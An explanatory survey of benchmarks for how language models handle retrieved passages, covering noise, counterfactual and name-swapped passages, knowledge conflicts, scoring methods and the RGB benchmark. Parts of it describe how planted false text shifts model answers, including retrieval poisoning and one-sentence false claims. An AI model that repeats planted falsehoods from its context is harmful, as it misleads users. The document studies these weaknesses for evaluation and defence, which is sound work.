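# Context faithfulness and noise robustness in language models given retrieved passages: what the benchmarks measure and where they disagree

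## What happens when a model is given retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages of text and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. The passages can supply facts that are more obscure or newer than those in the model's training data, without anyone retraining the model.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and used a neural network to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject. A second network turned each question into a vector, and the system retrieved the few passages whose vectors matched it best. It joined each of these passages to the question separately, and a language model with 400 million parameters produced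 the answer from the combined text, giving more weight to the better matches. Later systems often put all the passages into one prompt. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, call the steps indexing (cutting up and encoding the documents), retrieval, augmentation (putting the passages in the input) and generation. Tests of context faithfulness and noise robustness concern generation, when the passages are already in the input, and measure what the model does with them.

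The model does not have to use the passages. Lewis and colleagues looked at items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, for which the search step had retrieved no passage containing the answer. Their system still got 11.8% of them right. A system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero, so at least some of the correct answers must have come from training.

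### Stored knowledge and the closed-book question

A model's stored knowledge is what it can recall without any passage. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because it is held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Researchers usually test what a model has stored by asking it questions without supplying any text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) called this closed-book question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, and trained models of several sizes to do it. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, a model with 220 million parameters answered 29.1% correctly and one with 11 billion answered 50.1%.

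A model's score with retrieved passages is hard to interpret without its closed-book score, measured without passages. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 11% of the paper's Natural Questions items closed-book and 56% with the passage that contained the answer, so most of the model's correct answers depended on the passage. The closed-book score can also show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, rather than setting it aside to follow the prompt. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked a question about the same fact. When the question was who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true answer. Several of them could not name a single author even without the false statement, so they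 had no stored answer for it to override.

However, a model's recall on closed-book questions depends on how the question is worded. In the same experiments, rewording the question while keeping the model and the false statement fixed changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). A single wording therefore gives a poor estimate of what a model has stored, or of how reliably it gives that answer despite a false statement.

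### Four passages for one question

Suppose the question is "Who discovered penicillin?", and the model, asked closed-book, answers correctly that it was Alexander Fleming. A tester could put any of these passages in front of it:

- **Gold passage**, which contains the correct answer: "In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes. He named the active substance penicillin."
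- **On-topic distractor**, about the question's subject but without the answer: "In 1940 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain showed at Oxford that penicillin could cure infected mice."
- **Random passage**, unrelated to the question: "Sea otters often wrap themselves in kelp before they sleep, which keeps them from drifting."
- **Counterfactual passage**, altered or written to support a false answer: "In 1928 Joseph Lister noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes. He named the active substance penicillin."

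The on-topic distractor is entirely accurate, but it contains two plausible names from the right field, and a model that relies more on matching words than on understanding the passage may answer with one of them.

Noise robustness is keeping the right answer when useless or misleading passages are added. A model is robust on this item if it answers "Fleming" with the gold passage alone and still answers "Fleming" after the tester adds the passages about mice and sea otters. Context faithfulness is giving the answer that the supplied passages support, whether or not it is true. With only the gold passage, a faithful model and a robust model give the same answer. With only the counterfactual passage, the faithful answer is "Joseph Lister", so a model that answers "Fleming" is robust but unfaithful.

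Given only the on-topic distractor, a strictly faithful model would abstain, replying that the passage does not contain the answer, even though it could have supplied "Fleming" from stored knowledge. Abstaining suits a tool that answers from a company's own contracts, but probably not a general assistant, so whether it is the right behavior depends on what the system is for.

### Where two answers can collide

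Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort conflicts by where the competing answers come from.

In a context-memory conflict, a passage and the model's stored knowledge give different answers. The Lister passage creates one for any model that has stored Fleming's name. Xu and colleagues name two main causes: the world has changed since training, or someone has put false text where the search step will find it. A model should follow a passage about last month's election and reject a forged one, but the two may look much alike. Xu and colleagues also point out that whether a passage creates a conflict depends on the model. The Lister passage contradicts nothing in a model that never stored Fleming's name, so testers have to select items that match the tested model's stored knowledge.

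Inter-context conflict occurs when passages in the same prompt disagree, as the Fleming and Lister passages do. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) covers this case with 5,781 items, in which the disagreement may come from misinformation, differing dates or an ambiguous name. The seven models in that study handled such conflicts poorly and tended to favour whichever evidence appeared earlier in the prompt. Passage order can therefore affect the results of any test that puts several passages in one prompt.

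Intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within a model's stored knowledge. For example, the model answers "Fleming" to one phrasing of the question and "Florey" to another, usually because its training data was inconsistent. Researchers have studied this kind of conflict far less, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier papers. One came from Isabelle Augenstein's group at the University of Copenhagen, and Augenstein describes the result in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025). The group compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or are in dispute. Altered passages were more persuasive on the fixed facts, although one would expect them to shift a model's answer most easily where training had left it with contradictory versions. If that holds generally, a benchmark built from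 fixed facts will overstate how readily models accept corrections to facts that have changed.

### The same words for different things

These papers use the word "relevant" differently. In *The Power of Noise*, a relevant document is one that contains the answer, and *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) keeps that usage in its retest. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the benchmark RAG-Bench, uses "relevant retrieval noise" for passages that lack the answer. One paper can therefore find that relevant passages help and another that they hurt, and both can be correct because they refer to different passages.

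Papers also define "noise" differently. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the news-based benchmark RGB, defines noisy documents as on-topic ones that don't contain the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues use the word for random text. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to seven things, including spelling mistakes and questions with false premises, and calls on-topic distractors "supportive noise".

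| Paper | Contains the answer | On-topic, no answer | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues | gold, relevant | distracting | random |
| Chen and colleagues | positive | noisy, negative | no separate term |
| Fang and colleagues | golden | relevant noise | irrelevant noise |
| Wu and colleagues | golden | supportive noise | semantic noise |

Papers still use different terms for noise. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on how confident models should be in their answers, uses "relevant noise" for passages without the answer. The names for conflicts also vary. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) uses "internal conflict" for a clash between the model and a passage, but a reader of Xu and colleagues would probably take the term to mean a clash within the model's memory.

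### Turning a response into a score

Suppose the answer key, the response that a benchmark counts as correct, is "Alexander Fleming", and the model replies "It was Alexander Fleming."

Contains-answer scoring counts a response as correct if the answer key appears anywhere in it, so this response is correct. Strict exact match requires the response to equal the key, so the extra words "It was" make it wrong. Testers often ignore capitals, punctuation and articles when comparing the two, but this response would still be wrong because "It was" would remain.

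F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the four words in the response are in the key, so precision is 0.5. Both words of the key are in the response, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

In the remaining method, a second language model uses the question and the answer key to judge whether the response is correct. Any competent grader would mark this response correct.

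Each scoring method misjudges some answers. Contains-answer scoring marks "Fleming" wrong because the reply lacks the full key, "Alexander Fleming". Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with "Roosevelt" when the key is "President Roosevelt". Contains-answer scoring also marks "Joseph Lister, not Alexander Fleming" correct because the reply contains the key. This second error matters most in conflict tests, where a response may well mention both candidate answers. F1 does little better, giving the same wrong reply a score of 0.57.

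Strict exact match tends to understate accuracy. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 responses that it had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Some of the others gave a fuller form of the right name, some were correct answers missing from the key, and some were responses to questions that can't be answered without knowing when they were asked. The size of the penalty depends on how wordy a model's answers are. In RAG-Bench, the same ChatGPT responses, generated with only the gold passage, score 60.5 on strict exact match and 74.0 on F1.

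A second model, used as a grader, can handle nicknames and negations that string matching gets wrong. But it also makes mistakes, and changing the grader or its instructions can change the verdict.

Papers also use the term "exact match" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues describe their method as "exact matching", and Mazuryk and colleagues refer to "exact-match evaluation", but both count a response as correct if it contains the key. Fang and colleagues use "exact match" in the strict sense. Exact-match figures from different papers therefore may not be comparable.

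Wu and colleagues have models choose among the correct answer, two false ones and "Uncertain" instead of answering in free text. This makes scoring trivial, but it also shows the model the correct answer, which no ordinary user would do.

### What the designer of a benchmark decides

The scorer is one of four choices behind every benchmark of this kind. The others are the passages, the instruction and the answer key.

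Test passages can come from a real search or be made artificially by the tester. Artificial passages allow tight control, since the tester can change one name and leave everything else alone, but they make conflicts look more common than they are. Augenstein's group compared artificial datasets with evidence gathered from real sources for checking claims. They found that knowledge conflicts were rare in the retrieved evidence and that the artificial datasets exaggerated how often models reject the passages they are given. A failure rate on artificial conflicts therefore doesn't estimate how often a working system will fail.

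The instructions in the prompt can affect a model's score more than the passages do. Chen and colleagues warn the model that documents may contain errors and tell it what sentence to use if it abstains. Cuconasu and colleagues ask for an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) copied from the documents. Mazuryk and colleagues reran the Cuconasu set-up on Llama 3 with only the gold passage in the prompt, and the model scored 14.6%. With the same passages, it scored 87.0% after they put the prompt in the chat format the model was trained on, allowed longer responses, and dropped the five-token limit and the option to abstain. It is therefore worth checking the prompt before drawing conclusions about a model from a low score in this literature.

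A benchmark's answer key depends on what its designer thinks the model ought to do. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters*, object that earlier work on conflicts largely assumed that a task should always rely on the supplied passage, although tasks differ in how much they call for it. In the penicillin example, if the Lister passage is the only one in the prompt, a designer testing context faithfulness would mark "Joseph Lister" as correct, while one testing resistance to misinformation would mark "Alexander Fleming" as correct. A model that always repeats its passage would get full marks on the first test and none on the second.

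## False passages made by swapping a name and by rewriting the text

The passage that credits Joseph Lister with penicillin differs from the true one by a single name. The rest of the text still fits Fleming better, since Lister died in 1912 and can't have noticed a mould in 1928. A model that has learned Lister's dates could therefore detect the mismatch. To remove it, a tester has to write a new passage whose details all fit Lister.

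Researchers have built conflict tests both by swapping names and by rewriting passages. An early study that swapped names concluded that models tend to rely on what they learned in training over the passage. Two years later, a study that used newly written passages concluded that models readily accept false evidence. The models in both studies are now several generations old and their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the two methods and argue about why the results differed.

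### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions from Natural Questions and NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles. They used software to select the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or place, and to replace every mention of that answer in the gold passage. In the edited passage for a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the country declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917.

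For the main experiment, the software drew each replacement at random from the other answers of the same type in the same dataset. People graded 80 to 100 of the edited Natural Questions passages and found the new name grammatical in 84% of them, compared with 98% for unedited passages. When they marked the answer, they chose the substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the expected answer in unedited passages. Even careful human readers would therefore fall well short of a perfect score on this test.

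Longpre and colleagues' main model was T5, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage beside each question, so it could learn to read the passages but could also memorize the answers. They then tested it on gold passages before and after the swap, and counted only the questions it had answered correctly before the swap.

Each response then fell into one of three groups: the original answer, the substitute, or anything else. From the first two groups the researchers calculated the memorization ratio:

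memorization ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses that gave the original answer and *p*ₛ is the share that gave the substitute. A model would score 0% if it never gave the original answer and 100% if it never gave the substitute.

For new questions whose answers had also appeared in the training set, T5's ratio was 27.1%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reports the shares from the earlier study as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, which gives a ratio of 17 / (17 + 47), or about 27%. The ratio leaves out the remaining 36% of responses, which gave a third answer.

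That omission makes the ratio easy to misread. In a conference poster, Longpre and colleagues describe T5 as repeating the original answer 29.5% of the time on Natural Questions, but that figure is the memorization ratio for questions in the training set. The original answer never made up much more than 20% of all this model's responses.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the third answers and found that 20% were other forms of the original answer or the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which strict exact match had rejected. The model had made up nearly half. Even when the researchers avoided creating a conflict by replacing a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", T5 gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

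### Why T5 went back to its stored answers

T5 mostly returned to answers it had seen in training. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On NewsQA it was 9.3%. For familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

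The memorization ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. This is as one would expect if the model learns how much to rely on its passages from how useful they were in training.

Chen, Zhang and Choi tested the same idea with Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that reads up to 100 passages together. They swapped the answer in every passage that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1% for a version trained and tested with one passage per question, and 3.6% for a version trained and tested with 100. The search step had found the answer 48.5% of the time with one passage and 88.7% of the time with 100.

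The most informative version was trained with 100 passages but tested with only one, and its ratio was 1.5%. A single passage with a swapped name was therefore enough to change the answer, provided the model had been trained on passages that usually contained the answer. The pattern was weaker on TriviaQA, where the same setup gave a ratio of 13.3%, still far below the 34.8% for the version trained with one passage.

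The habit was also easy to train away. Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to T5's training data, which cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on unedited NewsQA items by 4.4 percentage points. The 2021 result is therefore much stronger evidence about how people trained question-answering systems at the time than about language models in general.

### Writing a false passage from scratch

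Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, objected that passages made by swapping a name were too easy to recognize as false. In their example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

They built their alternative in four steps. They started with 14,267 short factual questions from PopQA, which were generated from Wikidata, and 2,290 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning.

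1. Each model answered the questions closed-book and wrote a paragraph of supporting background. The researchers discarded responses in which the model said it didn't know.
2. They chose an opposing answer, for PopQA usually another name of the same type, and asked ChatGPT to write evidence for it. The prompt allowed ChatGPT to invent content, as long as the result was realistic.
3. A separate model checked that each paragraph really supported its answer. It agreed with human judgement on 99% of 200 sampled items.
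4. Each tested model saw its own paragraph and answered the question again. If the answer changed, the researchers dropped the item, on the grounds that the model had no firm answer to contradict.

These filters removed many questions, leaving 7,947 PopQA items for ChatGPT and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model. Because each model had its own set of questions, differences between their results partly reflect which items remained.

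When a model's stored answer was wrong, the study used the true answer from PopQA as the opposing answer. For instance, ChatGPT said that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right (44.4% and 44.6%), so in many of the cases the study counts as giving way to a contradicting passage, the model was accepting a correction.

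Xie and colleagues gave both kinds of passage to the same models. In the main test, the models chose between the stored answer, the opposing answer and "Uncertain", which removed nearly all the third answers that had complicated the T5 results. With swapped names, the models often kept their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. With newly written passages, they usually switched. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its stored answer despite a newly written passage, and attributed 34 to ambiguous questions, common sense or questions that gave the answer away. These passages included claims that snow is black and that EuroBasket 1953 was a cycling event.

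Since the models and questions were the same, this comparison is the best evidence that how the passage is made matters. But the two kinds of passage differed in more than coherence. The name-swapped passages started as the tested model's own paragraphs supporting its stored answer, full of details that pointed to that answer, while the rewritten passages supported the opposing answer from the first line. Models were also instructed to use both the given information and their own knowledge, so keeping a stored answer didn't break the instructions.

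### When supporting and opposing passages appear together

Xie and colleagues then put the model's own paragraph and the opposing passage in one prompt, in random order. On PopQA, ChatGPT chose its stored answer 42.7% of the time and the opposing answer 56.7%. Both ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their stored answers much more often than when the prompt contained only opposing text, and the researchers call this confirmation bias.

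The label is a little strong for ChatGPT, which still gave the opposing passage's answer more often than not. The label fits GPT-4 more clearly. Its memorization ratio reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, and it kept many of its stored answers even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one.

A further experiment gives better evidence of the bias. The researchers cut one of the two passages down to a bare answer and left the other intact. When they cut the opposing passage, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7% with both passages intact. Cutting the passage that supported ChatGPT's stored answer had almost no effect, and the model still gave that answer 43.9% of the time.

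The arrangement of the passages also mattered. ChatGPT gave its stored answer 46.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 40.0% when it came second. Given one passage on each side, it chose "Uncertain" for about a third of StrategyQA items but almost never for PopQA items. When the researchers split the passage ChatGPT had preferred into separate facts, as a search step might return them, and left the opposing passage intact, it switched to the opposing passage in 38.2% of cases.

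Chen, Zhang and Choi had already found that Fusion-in-Decoder rarely produced a stored answer that no passage supported, but when passages disagreed, it tended to give the answer that matched its stored knowledge. Models from two rather different generations thus used memory mainly to choose between conflicting passages.

### Newer models, with and without a prior answer

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five more recent models in May 2026. The test used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it in one flat sentence of the form "The director of this film is that person."

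In the simplest condition, the model saw the false sentence and then the question. In another, the model first answered the question without any added text. It then received a second message with the false sentence, a statement that this new source disagreed, and the same question. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the false answer, with closed-book accuracy for comparison.

| Model | Correct closed-book | False sentence alone | After answering first | After answering first, obscure subjects | After answering first, well-known subjects |
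|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

Four of the five models nearly always repeated the sentence when it was shown alone. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.7% of the time even on well-known subjects, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result. It also doesn't show that the models believed the sentence. A user who states a fact and immediately asks about it may well want the answer from the statement, and the prompt included no instruction to check it. Whether a high rate counts as good performance depends on the benchmark. FaithEval, for example, gives credit for following a false passage.

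Most of the models followed the sentence less once they had given their own answers. DeepSeek showed the largest drop, but it kept its first answer only about 21% of the time, because about a quarter of its responses in this condition matched neither answer.

A reminder of the earlier answer had less effect on some models. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of what it had said and then gave the false sentence, it followed the sentence 98.2% of the time, and Claude did so 94.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat such a reminder as more information from the user, and respond differently only when the earlier answer is part of the conversation. That may be right, but only the two-message version included a statement that a new source disagreed. That statement could account for some of the drop, and no condition tested it separately. Telling a model which source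 to use had a larger effect than either change, although Sun and colleagues found that models can't fully suppress stored knowledge even when instructed to.

These results are for one-sentence claims, while a RAG system supplies retrieved passages, which are longer and less blunt. Augenstein reports that with real evidence for checking claims, models were less faithful to long contexts and made more use of text from fact-checking sites, probably because it is assertive and to the point. A false claim is close to its most persuasive when it is a short, confident sentence placed directly before the question, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how often Claude would repeat an error from a retrieved document.

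### Well-known facts and absurd substitutes

In the two-message test, models gave up their answers more often when the subject was obscure than when it was well known. The difference was 23.6 percentage points for Claude and 30.8 for Llama. (The paper's discussion once gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but that is the rate for obscure facts. The results show 71.0% for well-known ones.) Gemini followed the sentence almost regardless of how well known the subject was, and its small popularity effect disappeared when the analysis counted responses that matched neither answer.

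Popularity presumably matters because popular facts appear more often in training data. If so, the effect should weaken in models trained on enough text to learn rare facts well too. The results of Fouilhé and colleagues, who used short false statements about capital cities, partly fit this explanation. In 17 of their 31 models, the model kept its stored answer more often for countries that people write about more, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. The researchers suggest the amount of training data as one explanation, but note that they estimated how often each country appears from public text, which may not resemble Qwen3's training data.

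Augenstein reports that, in her group's tests, a fact's changeability was a better predictor than its popularity of whether a model resisted a passage. Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata page and found none after accounting for popularity. The two results may not conflict, because PopQA contains few facts that change (its questions are mostly about settled matters, such as who directed a film) and the edit count included edits unrelated to the question.

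A random substitute can also be absurd, which makes resistance hard to interpret. In the 2026 items, the American politician Rand Paul's father was an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, and the director of *Breaking Bad* was John Farrow, who died more than four decades before the series began. Llama was the only one of the five models to resist a single sentence much more when the subject was well known, and some of the items it resisted were absurd in this way. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 items that Llama had resisted and reran the two-message analysis, the popularity effect shrank but didn't disappear.

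When Longpre and colleagues deliberately made absurd substitutions, replacing a date or number with a name or place, T5's memorization ratio was at least 83% on familiar answers. A test of context faithfulness would count the memorized answers as failures, though most people would call them sensible. On familiar questions, T5 was also more likely to accept a false name if it belonged to someone famous. Names drawn at random from a long list will mostly be obscure, so using them may make models look more resistant than they would be to a well-chosen false name.

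### Does coherence explain the old disagreement?

Jeripity Venkata argues that the 2021 and 2023 studies disagree because the swapped names in the older study left clues that the passages were false, while the newer study used fluently written passages without those clues. Models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the older study and followed it about 96% of the time in the newer one, which the paper reports as a difference of 49 percentage points.

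As described, that subtraction compares the share of responses that followed the passage with the share that ignored it. If 47% ignored the passage, at most 53% followed it, and the gap to 96% would be about 43 points. In Chen, Zhang and Choi's table, however, 47% is the share of responses that followed the passage, and only 17% kept the original answer. So the gap in following is about 49 points, but the paper has mislabelled the 47%.

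The 96% figure matches only one result in Xie and colleagues, for ChatGPT given two opposing passages and no supporting one, where the memorization ratio was 3.7%. The two studies are about 23 points apart on that ratio (27% and 4%). The rest of the 49-point gap, which is more than half of it, has little to do with whether models preferred their memory. It comes largely from answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the passage, which made up 36% of T5's responses and were almost impossible in a multiple-choice test.

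Coherence probably explains part of what remains, since Xie and colleagues saw the same models respond differently to the two kinds of passage. Fouilhé and colleagues add some support. When they replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. But they also found that adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one mid-sized Pythia model. In other model families the effect was inconsistent and often went the other way. At least for Pythia, then, much of the apparent effect of a persuasive passage may come from the longer prompt.

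Two results suggest that coherence is not the whole explanation. After training with a good search step, Fusion-in-Decoder almost always gave the swapped name when it gave either that or the original answer. The 2026 models followed a single sentence with no supporting detail. The simplest explanation that fits all the results is that models accept a false claim when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it and they are used to finding answers in the prompt. Elaborate writing seems to help mainly when there is competing evidence, as when ChatGPT also saw a passage supporting the other answer.

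That reading is still untested on current models. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the 2026 experiment didn't vary the coherence of the false text. A fairly small study could do so by using a swapped and a rewritten version of the same passage for each question, scoring both the same way, and choosing substitutes that are at least possible.

### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that determine which of the two sources an answer comes from. Most of this work concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each layer of a model has many heads, which can specialize in different things.

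Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues that found "memory heads", which mainly help the model recall what it learned in training, and "context heads", which mainly bring in information from the prompt. A head that mostly does one job can also do some of the other. If the division were stable, it would be simple to control a model by turning down the memory heads when it should follow its passages and the context heads when it shouldn't.

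According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that an attention head can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. A head that favours the prompt for one false statement may favour memory for a slightly different one, so adjusting a single head may not push the model reliably in either direction. The effects of adjusting several heads also don't simply add up. Li and colleagues propose a way to make such adjustments more robust.

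The heads may also be only part of the mechanism. Jeripity Venkata describes another study that traced failures to follow a passage partly to heads that lose the copied text, and partly to feed-forward layers, the blocks between the attention layers, which overwrite it with stored knowledge. Augenstein's group found that removing most of the feed-forward neurons it examined did not change the model's predictions much. Many researchers have assumed that feed-forward layers hold most of a model's facts, but the group suspects that the attention weights store more than researchers had thought.

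Fouilhé and colleagues instead measured which answer a model favoured after each layer, by passing its intermediate state directly to the final output step and skipping the remaining layers. In every model family they tested, the stored capital and the false one separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows roughly where the preference becomes visible, but not which attention heads produce it.

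## RGB: four abilities tested on news questions

Most of the conflict tests described so far give a model one or two passages. A real search step returns several, and often only some of them contain the answer. In 2023 Chen and colleagues built the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark, or RGB, to test models on such mixed results. It separately tests whether a model can find the answer among noisy documents, abstain when no document contains it, combine facts from several documents, and spot factual errors in the documents. The 2023 scores are dated, but researchers still run the benchmark and build on it.

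### From news articles to test items

Chen and colleagues wanted questions that models couldn't answer from memory, so they started with recent news. They had ChatGPT write a question and a short answer from each article, then checked the answers by hand and dropped questions that would be difficult for a search engine. For each remaining question, they fetched ten web pages through Google, cut the text into chunks of up to 300 tokens, and used a retrieval model to pick the 30 chunks that best matched the question. These chunks and the search-result snippets became the documents.

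A document counts as positive if it contains the answer and as negative if it doesn't. Because every document came from a search on the question, the negative ones are mostly on-topic distractors, such as a report on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature for a question about the 2022 prize.

RGB has 600 base questions, 200 that require combining facts, and 200 that test how models handle false documents. Half of each set is in English and half in Chinese, so each question in the two smaller sets accounts for one percentage point of the score in its language. Each prompt contains five documents because the models of the time could take only short inputs.

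All four tests use the same instruction, so the model has to work out which of three replies to give. The instruction states that the documents may contain noise or factual errors. If the documents contain the correct answer, the model should give it. If they don't, it should reply with a fixed sentence about "insufficient information in documents". If some documents contain factual errors, it should reply with another fixed sentence saying so, and then give the correct answer.

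| Test | The five documents | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness | Positive and negative, in a set ratio | The response contains the answer |
| Negative rejection (abstention) | All negative | The response gives the fixed refusal |
| Information integration | Positive ones for each part of the question, plus some negative | The response contains every part of the answer |
| Counterfactual robustness | Positive ones with the answer changed by hand | The response gives the fixed warning, then the true answer |

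For refusals and warnings, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge whether a response conveyed the right message in other words.

### More noise, fewer copies of the answer

In the noise test, the researchers raised the share of negative documents from 0 to 0.8. The table shows the percentage accuracy in English of ChatGPT (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the time) and ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model from China.

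| Noise ratio | Documents with the answer | Documents without it | ChatGPT | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 96.33 | 91.33 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 94.67 | 89.67 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 94.00 | 83.00 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 90.00 | 77.33 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 76.00 | 57.33 |

The model is given five documents, so each added negative document replaces a positive one. By the last row, it has four distractors to ignore and only one document containing the answer, down from five. Chen and colleagues attribute the falling scores to noise, but the loss of positive documents could also lower them.

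A rough calculation shows how much the lost copies could matter. Suppose distractors did no harm, and ChatGPT failed to extract the answer from 24% of single positive documents because the text was badly cut or roundabout. If the failures were independent, it would miss the answer in both of two documents about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24) and score 94%. It actually scored 90% with two. The failures are surely not independent, and distractors must do some damage, but the numbers in the table can't separate the effect of distractors from that of lost copies.

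The actual share of noise in a prompt can also differ from the stated ratio. When a question has too few positive documents, RGB's code fills the gap with negative ones, so some prompts at ratio 0 may contain noise.

A cleaner design would hold the useful evidence fixed while adding distractors. RAG-Bench partly does this by pairing one correct passage with one bad one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, kept RGB's limit of five passages but filled the places for positive passages with copies of the same one or two gold passages, so replacing two of the five with distractors removed no information. With a plain prompt, accuracy on the questions that the models answered fell from 56.9% to 54.9%. This 2.0-point drop is close to the 2.3 points ChatGPT lost in RGB at the same noise ratio. However, accuracy in RGB drops steeply at a noise ratio of 0.8,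 and Setiawan didn't test that much noise.

Chen and colleagues traced the wrong answers to three main causes, with examples from ChatGLM2-6B:

- **Distance within a document.** A report mentioned the Qatar Open at the start and named the losing finalist, Anett Kontaveit, much later. The model answered with Ons Jabeur, whom the winner had beaten in a different tournament.
- **Uncertain evidence.** Before Apple announced its headset, news sites speculated that it would be called Reality Pro. The model gave that name even though another document reported the real one, Vision Pro.
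- **Similar concepts.** Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, the model gave the revenue from cars, $16.86 billion, when the total was $18.76 billion.

The Apple and Tesla errors needed a distractor to supply the wrong answer. The tennis error began with a positive document that was hard to read, and a second, clearer report of the same final might have prevented it. Added noise and the loss of positive documents probably both contributed to the decline, but the published scores can't separate their effects.

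### Counting refusals

In the abstention test, all five documents are negative, so the model should decline to answer. Chen and colleagues scored each response twice, first by searching it for the fixed refusal and then by asking ChatGPT whether it amounted to a refusal. The rates are in percent.

| Model | Fixed phrase, English | Fixed phrase, Chinese | Judge, English | Judge, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
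| ChatGPT | 24.67 | 5.33 | 45.00 | 43.33 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.33 | 6.33 | 41.33 | 36.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.00 | 8.67 | 35.67 | 25.33 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.00 | 3.37 | 33.33 | 24.67 |
| BELLE-7B | 5.67 | 5.33 | 32.33 | 13.67 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 9.00 | 6.33 | 25.00 | 17.00 |

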